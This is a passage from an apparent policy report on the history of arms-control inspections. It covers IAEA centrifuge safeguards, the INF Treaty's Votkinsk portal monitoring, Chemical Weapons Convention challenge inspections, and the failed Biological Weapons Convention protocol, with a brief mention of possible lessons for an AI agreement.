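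Operators can keep most of their secrets. Durst and colleagues state that inspectors do not need to examine the internal details of the rotors, bearings or casings. Operators usually forbid video cameras in the hall and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there. In its guide for plant designers, the IAEA also suggests fixed inspection routes and visual barriers. It recommends covering equipment only where keeping inspectors out of an area would not protect the secret well enough.

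The chance of catching a cheat depends partly on the number of visits. If an illegal arrangement lasted one month and visits were spread randomly through the year, four visits would give about a 29 per cent chance of at least one falling in that month, and fourteen would give about 70 per cent. The real chance may be better, because since 1996 inspectors have also wiped surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium, which can reveal high enrichment after it has stopped. Visits are less suited to catching an operator who makes extra reactor-grade uranium from unreported feed, because the pipes may look normal and give normal measurements.

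### Brazil's screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was building an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges that its navy had developed. Brazil had condemned the NPT in the 1960s as an affront to its sovereignty and joined only in 1998. When IAEA inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil kept them from seeing many centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004).

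Brazil said it restricted inspectors' access for commercial reasons. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where others used one, which Brazil said gave it a significant advantage. Brazil reportedly feared that two hours' notice would be too short to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. In EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004), the science minister, Eduardo Campos, promised to help the inspectors while protecting Brazilian technology, "as all countries in the world do".

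The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure Brazil was not diverting material to weapons. More notice would have helped Brazil cover its bearings, but it would also have helped a dishonest operator disconnect illegal pipes. Precedent was a wider concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, noted that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, whose owners also had designs to protect.

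The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuge design came from than protecting trade secrets. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. Hiding the design's origin is therefore a plausible second motive, but the evidence does not establish that it was the main one. A design with foreign origins could also contain Brazilian improvements worth protecting.

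The agency could do its job without settling Brazil's motive. Inspectors returned on 19 October and reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves, though other components remained off limits (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). The pipes were more useful to inspectors than the hidden components because they showed how the centrifuges were connected. The compromise let Brazil keep the bearings in the plant's first module permanently covered, so it no longer needed extra time to hide them before each visit.

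Brazil therefore had a strong case for hiding the bearings, which inspectors do not normally need to see. Its case for the wider screening it had first insisted on was much weaker, since Brazil soon showed the inspectors more and still protected the bearings. The plant opened in May 2006.

### Why the bargains held

Inspections were easier to arrange because there were few centrifuge plants. Ten facilities at 4 to 14 unannounced visits each would need 40 to 140 visits a year. Governments could also negotiate over each plant's layout separately. The same Carnegie Endowment article put the agency's other inspected nuclear sites at 897, far too many to negotiate over every pipe and screen.

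Inspectors could also weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but a computation cannot be physically measured in this way. They did not have to judge an operator's intentions or understand the best parts of a design. The agency had numerical goals, such as detecting the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month. When an owner wanted to hide something, the owner and the agency could ask whether inspectors needed to see it to meet those goals.

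The Hexapartite agreement shared the burden of inspection more fairly than the NPT had. The United States and Britain, two of the six governments involved, had nuclear weapons and no treaty obligation to admit inspectors, but they promised to apply the same approach to their own centrifuge plants. That made it harder for a West German or Japanese company to complain that only its competitors were spared inspection. However, the IAEA later used different approaches for the plants in Brazil, China and Iran.

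Joint technical work let plant owners test a specific proposal instead of arguing about access in general. That work continues at Capenhurst in England, where Urenco, its three government owners, the United States and the IAEA have set up a centre to test inspection equipment and train inspectors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reports that the centre reuses a decommissioned centrifuge plant, so the partners can experiment on real equipment without interrupting a working business.

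The hosts also wanted things they could get only through a settlement. The industrial states wanted to join the NPT on terms their companies could accept. Brazil wanted to start its plant, and the IAEA had to approve the inspection arrangements first. In November 2004, Campos announced that the plant would start by the end of the year, while the agency was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The agency has much less influence over a state that no longer values its approval, and even a carefully negotiated system of visits stops working if the host suspends inspections, as Iran later did.

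## Challenge inspections, from the 1980s proposals to today

The IAEA's early inspectors visited plants that governments had declared, so a government could cheat by building an undeclared plant elsewhere. To address this problem, the United States proposed short-notice inspections of almost any site in the 1980s, first in talks on chemical weapons and then in talks on missiles. Both times, it accepted more limited inspections after the Soviet Union became willing to agree.

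### Missiles and the gate at Votkinsk

The missile talks finished first. In March 1987 American negotiators presented a draft of what became the INF Treaty, which would have let inspectors visit places in the Soviet Union that Moscow had not listed if the Americans suspected missiles were hidden there. This became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The demand was easy to make while everyone expected Moscow to refuse, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government was changing Soviet policy. In September 1986 it had joined Western governments in accepting on-site inspection of large troop movements in Europe, and by mid-1987 it was offering strict inspection of missile sites as well.

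American agencies now had to consider that Soviet inspectors might arrive at intelligence posts, nuclear weapons plants and factories that built secret aircraft. In August 1987 Washington dropped the demand. It said that the two sides were by then close to eliminating the missiles worldwide, and that a complete ban is easier to check. This was true, but it only partly explains the retreat, because a ban does not give inspectors access to an unlisted building where a missile may be hidden. The prospect of Soviet visits to American sites probably mattered at least as much.

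The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 let each side make short-notice inspections only at missile bases and support sites that the other had declared. Each could make 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host had nine hours to take them there.

Production needed a different arrangement because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike from outside, and missiles left the plant by rail in closed canisters. The Soviet Union could therefore have kept making SS-20 stages and shipped them out as SS-25s.

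To rule this out, the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gate around the clock. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes the large X-ray machine they installed, which scanned two thin slices of each canister rather than the whole missile. This was enough to show whether an SS-20 first stage was inside, either on its own or within the shell of an SS-25 stage. The Americans did not trust the markings on the outside, so they could also occasionally ask Soviet staff to open a canister and let them measure the stage. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

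The scanner still caused arguments. In March 1990, during a dispute over how it should operate, Soviet staff sent several missiles out of the gate before the Americans had scanned them. But the design was sound, for much the same reason as the yes-or-no radiation test in centrifuge plants. Missiles are large, the plant had few exits, and the inspectors had only one question to answer, so they never had to enter the factory.

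### The chemical draft with no right of refusal

Chemical weapons are much harder to check at a gate than missiles. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that inspectors can count objects such as missiles, which are few and easy to recognise, but have to rely on risk assessment and spot checks in most of the chemical field. Many ordinary factories handle chemicals that could also go into weapons, so a list of declared sites leaves out many places where a government could cheat.

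In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft of a chemical weapons treaty in Geneva. Its central provision was inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes that the proposal "truly shocked" other governments, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine inspections of each other's sites.

Soviet negotiators made one plainly fair objection, that the draft's compulsory inspections applied only to sites a government owned or controlled. That covered the whole Soviet chemical industry but left out much of the American one, which was private. In 1986 the United States changed the text to cover both. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his government would accept compulsory inspections without a right of refusal. That same month, the United States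 gave up its similar demand in the missile talks.

The American retreat on chemical weapons took longer. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a weaker version that gave the host more time and let it offer other evidence instead of granting full access. American officials worried mainly about what inspectors would learn at sites unrelated to chemical weapons, such as aircraft factories. The 1984 draft did have this problem, but it already had it when Bush presented it. Either his government had not thought the draft through or it had not expected Moscow to accept.

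Some other countries wanted a political body to approve each request before inspectors could set out. Under the compromise that negotiators reached in 1992, a host may not refuse a challenge inspection, but it may limit what the inspectors see.

### From the request to the report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the convention. Its Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the work, and a director-general runs its staff. A state that wants a challenge inspection sends the council and the director-general a request naming the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the site, the suspected violation and an observer it would like to send. The director-general must notify that country at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

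The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Eleven members can therefore let an inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. Most other important decisions need a two-thirds majority, which is 28 members. If the convention had required that majority to approve each request, 14 unwilling members could have blocked every inspection. Negotiators of the biological weapons protocol later argued over whether its investigations should go ahead unless members voted to stop them, or only if members voted to approve them.

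Once the team has landed, the main argument is likely to be about the perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors may examine. The requesting state proposes one, which must run at least ten metres outside any building. The host can propose a wider one that takes in the whole of the requested area. If the two sides cannot agree, the host's line stands, and the team still has a right to access within the requested area. These are the latest times that the convention allows:

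| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team lands |
| The host proposes its own perimeter | 24 hours after the team lands |
| The host brings the team to the site | 36 hours after the team lands |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The host lets the team inside the requested area | 108 hours after the team lands |
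| The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 84 hours after access begins |

A host that used every hour allowed would have five days between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. A government could move some weapons out undetected during that time, although Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the vehicle records would prevent this. Up to a day can pass between the warning and the first record, and the host keeps the records itself until the inspectors arrive. A government could use that day to drive away gas cylinders, but it would have much more trouble removing a production line or cleaning the residues out of a ventilation system.

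Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate managed access. The host may remove secret papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about what a plant makes. It may ask the team to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

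The inspectors then report what they found and how far the host co-operated. The Council reviews the report and considers whether the host has broken the convention, which the inspectors do not decide. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can recommend that an abusive accuser pay for the inspection.

### The British trials

Managed access would not have satisfied anyone if some buildings were too secret to show at all. In the late 1980s, while the negotiations were still under way, Britain began to test whether such buildings existed by holding practice challenge inspections at its own government facilities. Inspectors tried to determine whether a site was breaking the rules, while its managers tried to satisfy them without revealing secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

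*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records lessons from a talk by John Walker of the British Foreign Office. The main finding was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". Sites had to prepare carefully and keep access limited. They did best when they were open about everything that was not secret, because inspectors were then readier to believe them about the rest. Staff could often answer a question with paperwork the site already kept for domestic regulators, without opening a door. When they did not know an answer, it was better to go and find it than to guess. Inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led when staff seemed eager to guide them.

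These results seriously weaken the claim that some sites must be off limits. The people who ran the trials had real secrets to protect and still found ways to let someone in. But "some form of access" may not be enough to settle an accusation, since an inspector who is let into a room still can't see what has been covered. The inspectors were also a British team in a British building and, as in any trial, were not trying to steal anything.

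Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States have also held trials. Tucker notes that all of them used teams of about ten people. In May 2002 a workshop in Washington considered a larger inspection, based on an invented accusation against a 700-acre chemical complex, that would need 30 inspectors. In the scenario, only two airlines flew to the country from Amsterdam, and each had ten free seats a day, so the team could not arrive together. The OPCW also had no separate fund for challenge inspections and would have had to cancel routine ones to pay for this one.

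### American exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and Congress passed the American law to implement it in October 1998. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause.

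The warrant rule has the best justification. The American constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches, and the convention lets a host consider its constitutional obligations when it grants access, as long as it does not use them to conceal a violation. But a foreign government may base its request on secret intelligence that it would not show an American judge.

The ban on exporting samples is harder to defend. It protects companies from a foreign laboratory that tests for more than it should, but the convention already allows the host country to limit the analysis. Samples could still go to an approved American laboratory, though other governments would then have to trust the accused country's scientists.

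The president's veto is the hardest to justify. Managed access is meant to protect national security during an inspection, and the British trials suggest that it can. The veto lets the president refuse an inspection altogether, which the American draft of 1984 had ruled out.

The Americans also caused friction during the first inspections. Smithson writes that inspectors on one early visit had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, because it was not on the list of approved equipment. Escorts also rejected some equipment because the label on its sealing tape had a different name from the one in the inspection papers. Both sides later admitted mistakes, and the Americans were more co-operative on some later visits.

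Other disputes affected what the inspectors could verify. The inspectors wanted to tag enough shells in each store to check the declared stockpile and follow it until its destruction. American officials, worried about the cost and delay of sampling every tagged shell, first proposed two tags per store. They later agreed to three, but insisted on three even where a store held two different chemical agents. Smithson thinks those stores needed at least six. The officials also refused, on safety grounds, to let inspectors weigh large containers of agent, although industry regularly weighs containers of the same type. In the missile treaty, the United States had itself insisted on measuring Soviet missile stages rather than relying on trust.

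Meanwhile, American chemical companies were not inspected, because the US government had not yet declared their plants. By June 1999 inspectors had made 120 visits to commercial plants in other countries. Officials from Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until the United States submitted its declaration. West Germany and Japan had made the same complaint about the NPT, but it was better founded this time, because the United States had accepted the same obligation as everyone else and was late in meeting it.

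### Accusations without requests

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. As of early December 2026, no later request was known, although there have been many accusations of violations.

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in the years after it took effect, which Iran denied. In January 2002 John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that challenge inspections might in some cases be the best way to resolve such concerns, but the United States never requested one.

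Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack that, by the American government's count, killed more than 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and gave them up for destruction. According to the OPCW (2026), its staff spent more than 11 years asking the Syrian government about gaps in that declaration and consistently reported that it was neither accurate nor complete. No state used its right to send inspectors to a suspect site. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors search places that Syria had never declared. In May 2026 they reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

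The United States (2025) later complained to the Executive Council that the world tolerated the Assad government's "facade of engagement for a decade". The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the United States, which could have requested a challenge inspection at any time in those years.

Other governments have used milder procedures with Russia. Under Article IX of the convention, a state can ask another to explain a suspicious matter and expect an answer within ten days. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain sent Russia a joint request under this article on 5 March 2026. Russia replied eight days later, though a prompt reply is not necessarily useful. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI,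 says that governments had used the same procedure over the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and were still waiting for a credible response.

The most recent test is Sudan. In April 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it imposed sanctions that June. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on all parties to support an investigation, including through a challenge inspection, and on Washington to publish its evidence. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) pointed out that any party could request an inspection and that Sudan could not simply refuse it. In September 2026 the OPCW was still seeking clarification. The United States has told Sudan to admit its violations and co-operate, and the UK government's *Statement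 to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* pressed Sudan to release the findings of its own inquiry. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical* (Matiashe, 2026) reported that the Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November. Sudan itself holds a seat on the Council until May 2027.

### Why nobody asks

One possible explanation is that a request would expose intelligence sources. Naming a particular building reveals that someone has been watching it or talking about it. In the Washington workshop's scenario, the evidence included an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers, who might well have guessed how the accuser knew. This could explain why no government requested an inspection in Iran, but it does not explain the lack of a request in Syria in April 2018. The United States, France and Britain announced that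 the Barzah research centre near Damascus was part of a chemical weapons programme and bombed it, so requesting an inspection there would have revealed no more than they revealed anyway.

Fear of retaliation may restrain the United States in particular, since it has so many secret sites. Cuba had already accused it of violating the convention at its base at Guantanamo Bay. But more than 190 states have the right to request an inspection, and many of them have little to hide. A small country could still lose trade or aid in retaliation, so its government may prefer that another state make the request, and as a result each waits for the others.

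The risk that inspectors will find nothing seems to be a stronger reason. Tucker thought they were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. Suppose that a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is making weapons, and that an inspection would find proof half the time if it were. The inspectors would then find nothing 60 per cent of the time. After such a result, the accuser should still be about 67 per cent sure that the site was making weapons, but the accused could cite the report to other states, and the next request would be harder to justify.

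The inspections at Barzah before the bombing illustrate this worry. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered two inspections a year there. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW gave notice of a visit ten days later. Syria postponed it, citing security, and the team got in on 25 February but did not see every area. After the second inspection, that November, the OPCW reported finding no banned chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the convention. After the bombing five months later, scientists from the centre showed journalists the ruins and said they had been making medicines. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former American official, who warned that an investigation in Syria that found nothing would give Russia, Assad's ally, "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts".

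Greengarden thinks a challenge inspection would have worked better at Barzah, with less notice, wider sampling and an American observer. He is probably right about the notice, but the observer might not have been allowed in, because a host may refuse one. The inspectors must then record the refusal. If Syria was storing chlorine at Barzah, as Greengarden suspects, inspectors would also have had to show what it was for, since chlorine is widely used in industry.

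Another big reason governments have not requested challenge inspections is that they have other tools. The OPCW has sent special missions to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine, and most of these hosts wanted help. After a nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to confirm what it was. Ukraine asked for a technical visit in 2024, and laboratories found a riot-control gas in a grenade and soil from the front. The convention forbids using this gas in warfare. According to RUSI's article, a challenge inspection there is all but impossible, because both sides would have to agree to a ceasefire and keep it while the inspectors worked.

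Invited missions work well for establishing that a chemical weapon was used, since the evidence is usually on the victim's territory, but they are little use for finding a secret factory in the country that made it. Searching there requires either the suspect's co-operation or a challenge inspection. The availability of other tools therefore explains the lack of requests for challenge inspections in Britain and Ukraine much better than in Iran, or in Syria outside the few sites the Council had singled out.

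### Whether an unused right still deters

The right to demand a challenge inspection can deter cheating even if no state uses it. Some governments may have decided against a secret weapons programme because they feared an inspection, and they would have left no record of that decision. The threat might also make suspected states more willing to accept milder measures. But there is no direct evidence of either effect, and Assad's government in Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons for years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

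A potential cheat would also see that nobody has requested a challenge inspection in 29 years. That would have been quite unlikely if the chance of a request somewhere in the world had been more than about 10 per cent a year. Even at 10 per cent, if an inspection finds proof half the time, a cheat would face only about a one in twenty chance of exposure each year. A flagrant violation ought to raise the risk, but the governments that have accused Syria, Russia and Sudan of using chemical weapons have not requested an inspection of any of them. Experts were already warning in 2002 that the right to request an inspection would lose its credibility if nobody used it soon.

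Disuse has also left practical gaps in preparation. The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections and keeps equipment ready, but it depends on its members for other arrangements. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry, and 107 had supplied no information on which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Twenty had not replied fully, or at all, about visas. These are small administrative failures, but states could use them as excuses to delay a procedure whose deadlines are measured in hours. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November 2026 the organisation lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, mostly because of unpaid American contributions.

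The right to request a challenge inspection probably still helps deter a government at peace from building a permanent nerve-agent plant. Such a plant is hard to move and leaves traces, and few Council members would want to be seen protecting it. The right has done little to deter a government that is fighting a war, uses a common industrial chemical as a weapon and has a powerful ally. Better access rules would do little to change this, because the procedure depends on one government being willing to accuse another. An AI agreement could avoid that step if its inspections started automatically.

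## The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 1991 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, so it lost little by joining a treaty it could not verify. Compliance would also have been hard to inspect. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, but the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the only difference may be the owner's intent.

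Secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq later persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. When anthrax escaped from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western leaders confronted Moscow only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat research director, defected to Britain in late 1989, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), a British microbiologist's account of his visits to Soviet and Russian sites. Iraq also denied having a programme until a defector described it.

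### A study and a mandate

At the convention's 1991 review conference, the United States blocked proposals to start negotiating inspections and agreed only to a technical study by government experts, known as VEREX. *Arms Control*, a report by the American government's audit office, GAO, lists the United States among the countries that opposed an intrusive inspection regime.

The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Twelve of these, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and tracking scientific publications, could be carried out away from a suspect site. The other nine were on-site measures, including interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) recounts that the experts asked whether each measure could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it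 would affect commercial secrets. They concluded that some combinations of measures could provide useful information.

The results were cautious enough for both sides to use. In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Ward, the deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 to February 2001, calls them vague and inconclusive. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg, a scientist who campaigned for the protocol, treats them as proof that workable measures existed.

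The Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, also doubted that anyone could verify the convention. But it thought that greater openness might deter cheating, and in September 1994 a special conference agreed to negotiate. The mandate had four parts:

- *Compliance measures*, which could include inspections, were the main interest of Western governments.
- *Confidence-building measures* would build on the information about laboratories and defence programmes that parties had agreed to exchange since 1986.
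- *Definitions and objective criteria* were Russia's price for agreeing to negotiate.
- *Article X*, the convention's promise of scientific co-operation and trade for peaceful purposes, was the priority of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries.

The negotiators, who called themselves the Ad Hoc Group, began detailed work in July 1995 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. They had to agree on the text by consensus. From 1997 they worked from a "rolling text" in which square brackets marked disputed words, and by 2001 it contained about 1,400 brackets. On 30 March 2001, Tóth issued a complete 210-page text that included his own compromises (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*).

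### Declarations and visits

Tóth's text would have required each state first to describe any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it joined the convention, and any defensive programme from the previous ten years. Every year it would then have declared its biological defence work, its highest-containment laboratories, and certain other laboratories and factories, such as vaccine plants. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, supported the protocol and thought that these rules picked out the most relevant sites. But the rules could miss small biodefence sites, because the main threshold for declaring one was 15 staff or 15 person-years of work, although a further rule covered some of these.

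Under the draft protocol, a new international organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random, and between 6 and 30 would have gone to states that wanted technical help. No state would have received more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. If a country had 50 eligible sites and received the maximum of seven visits a year, each site would have been visited about once every seven years on average.

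In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq made more than 150 visits to 86 biological sites in six months, and in April 1997 they were still finding sites with equipment that Iraq should have declared. Iraq had lost a war and was under Security Council orders, so nobody expected other states to accept as much inspection. Even so, 120 visits spread across the world could not have come close to the same coverage.

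The host would have decided how much of a site the visitors saw. The visitors could not have taken samples, and their final report could not have mentioned any request that the host had refused. The last rule is hard to defend. A company may have a good reason to refuse access to part of a site, but other governments cannot judge that reason if they never learn of the refusal.

Supporters hoped visits would make cheating harder, but did not expect the visitors to find a weapon. A 1996 European Union paper rated the chance of uncovering concrete evidence as low. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who argued that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a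 secret site, where the risk of exposure was greater.

Ward replies that a single room could hold enough equipment for a devastating attack, and that a government could take over a legitimate factory and grow large quantities of an agent within days. The two arguments apply to programmes of different sizes, since random visits would have caused real trouble for one as large as Biopreparat but done little about a single room.

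### From a question to an investigation

Under the draft protocol, if a declaration looked wrong, another state or the organisation's director-general could ask for an explanation. The declaring state would have 30 days to answer in writing, and meetings would follow if the answer was unsatisfactory. The director-general could then suggest that the state offer a visit. If the state did not offer one within 21 days, the organisation's Executive Council of 51 states could order one by a two-thirds majority. If a site was missing from a declaration, the state under suspicion could choose a looser consultation procedure instead.

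Investigations were for more serious suspicions. The rules for starting one depended on what had happened and where:

| Reason for the request | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged attack on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
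| Suspicious outbreak of disease in the requesting state | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak in another state | Needs a majority in favour | 26 to start |
| Suspicious facility | Needs a majority in favour | 26 to start |

The investigation of a suspicious facility was the closest equivalent to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. Tóth's text would therefore have made it much easier to protect an accused state. An incident like the one at Sverdlovsk would have come under the fourth rule, so the accuser would have needed a majority. Ordering a clarification visit would have taken 34 votes, even though it was supposed to be the milder procedure.

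An investigation of a human outbreak could have covered up to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 kilometres in radius, and the team could have gone further only if the host agreed. The host would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would have had the final say on access.

### Practice visits

Several governments tested whether such visits would expose secrets. Before the negotiations began, the United Kingdom (1994) reported on a programme of practice inspections, and Pearson describes three more trials from 1996. Visitors to a Canadian defence research establishment found that comparing different records was the best way to clear up discrepancies. British and Brazilian officials jointly visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo. Even in a short time, they learned much more about the site than they could have from its declaration,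 and they reported no harm to commercial interests. An Australian team checked a random selection of production records at a commercial biotechnology company and concluded that inspectors could do this without disrupting production or endangering confidential information.

Later trials included more of the sites that worried drug companies. The United Kingdom's *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998) covers a research centre; Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden's *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998) covers a factory; and Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) covers a vaccine plant. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits reported during the negotiations, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. She writes that all of them led to the conclusion that visits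 would be useful and that hosts could protect their secrets. The United States submitted no official reports of its own.

So many similar results are good evidence that a prepared host can satisfy visitors without giving much away. But, as in the chemical trials, the teams were friendly, and most of these governments wanted the protocol. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial from the Harvard Sussex Program, sensibly proposed more trials between countries from different regional groups. The Australian team concluded that routine inspections would significantly deter violations, but trial visits to honest companies can't establish that.

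### Russian visitors at Pfizer

The visits that Britain, the United States and Russia exchanged were a harder test, because the visitors and hosts distrusted each other. In January 1991 British and American experts went to four Biopreparat institutes. Negotiating the terms had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

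The visitors learned from these evasions mainly because Pasechnik had already told them what the institutes did. Without his account, they would have found it much harder to tell a cover story from a real quarantine rule.

A Soviet team visited four American sites in return that December. It saw derelict equipment from the programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed the Americans were keeping it in reserve. In September 1992 the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected proprietary information.

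Western teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three they found evidence of Soviet weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But Russia defined a site by its legal boundary, so the teams could not fully explore neighbouring buildings belonging to a different organisation. Russia never let them into its military biological sites. Kelly concludes that managed access essentially failed because it depends on a high level of co-operation from the host.

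In February 1994, with 48 hours' notice, Russian teams visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut. The US government had equipped the Vigo plant to produce anthrax during the Second World War, and what remained was plainly from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The next month a Russian team went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which it suspected of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, it handled the Russian requests comfortably.

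Kelly thinks the American visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's commercial interests, but writes that they "sent shock waves through the American pharmaceutical industry". He thinks this reaction contributed to the American rejection of the protocol seven years later. But the visits were not a close model for the protocol, because officials from a rival government came to Pfizer to investigate a suspicion, whereas Tóth's random visits would have used international staff and carried no accusation.

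### What the drug companies wanted

American drug and biotechnology companies were especially concerned about their microbial strains. A strain can take years to develop, but a competitor might be able to grow it from a tiny sample. According to Rosenberg, the companies wanted to rule out routine visits, limit sampling to challenge investigations, control access to their sites, and keep confidential information out of declarations.

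Tóth's text clearly met the last three demands. Rosenberg says it met the first too, but this depends on what counts as routine. The text had no regular inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a state could not have opted out of the random visits. Most drug factories would still have been unlikely to receive one, since the text exempted most pharmaceutical sites from declaration and, at least until the protocol's first review conference, some of the declared production sites from random visits. Vaccine plants would have been more likely to be visited.

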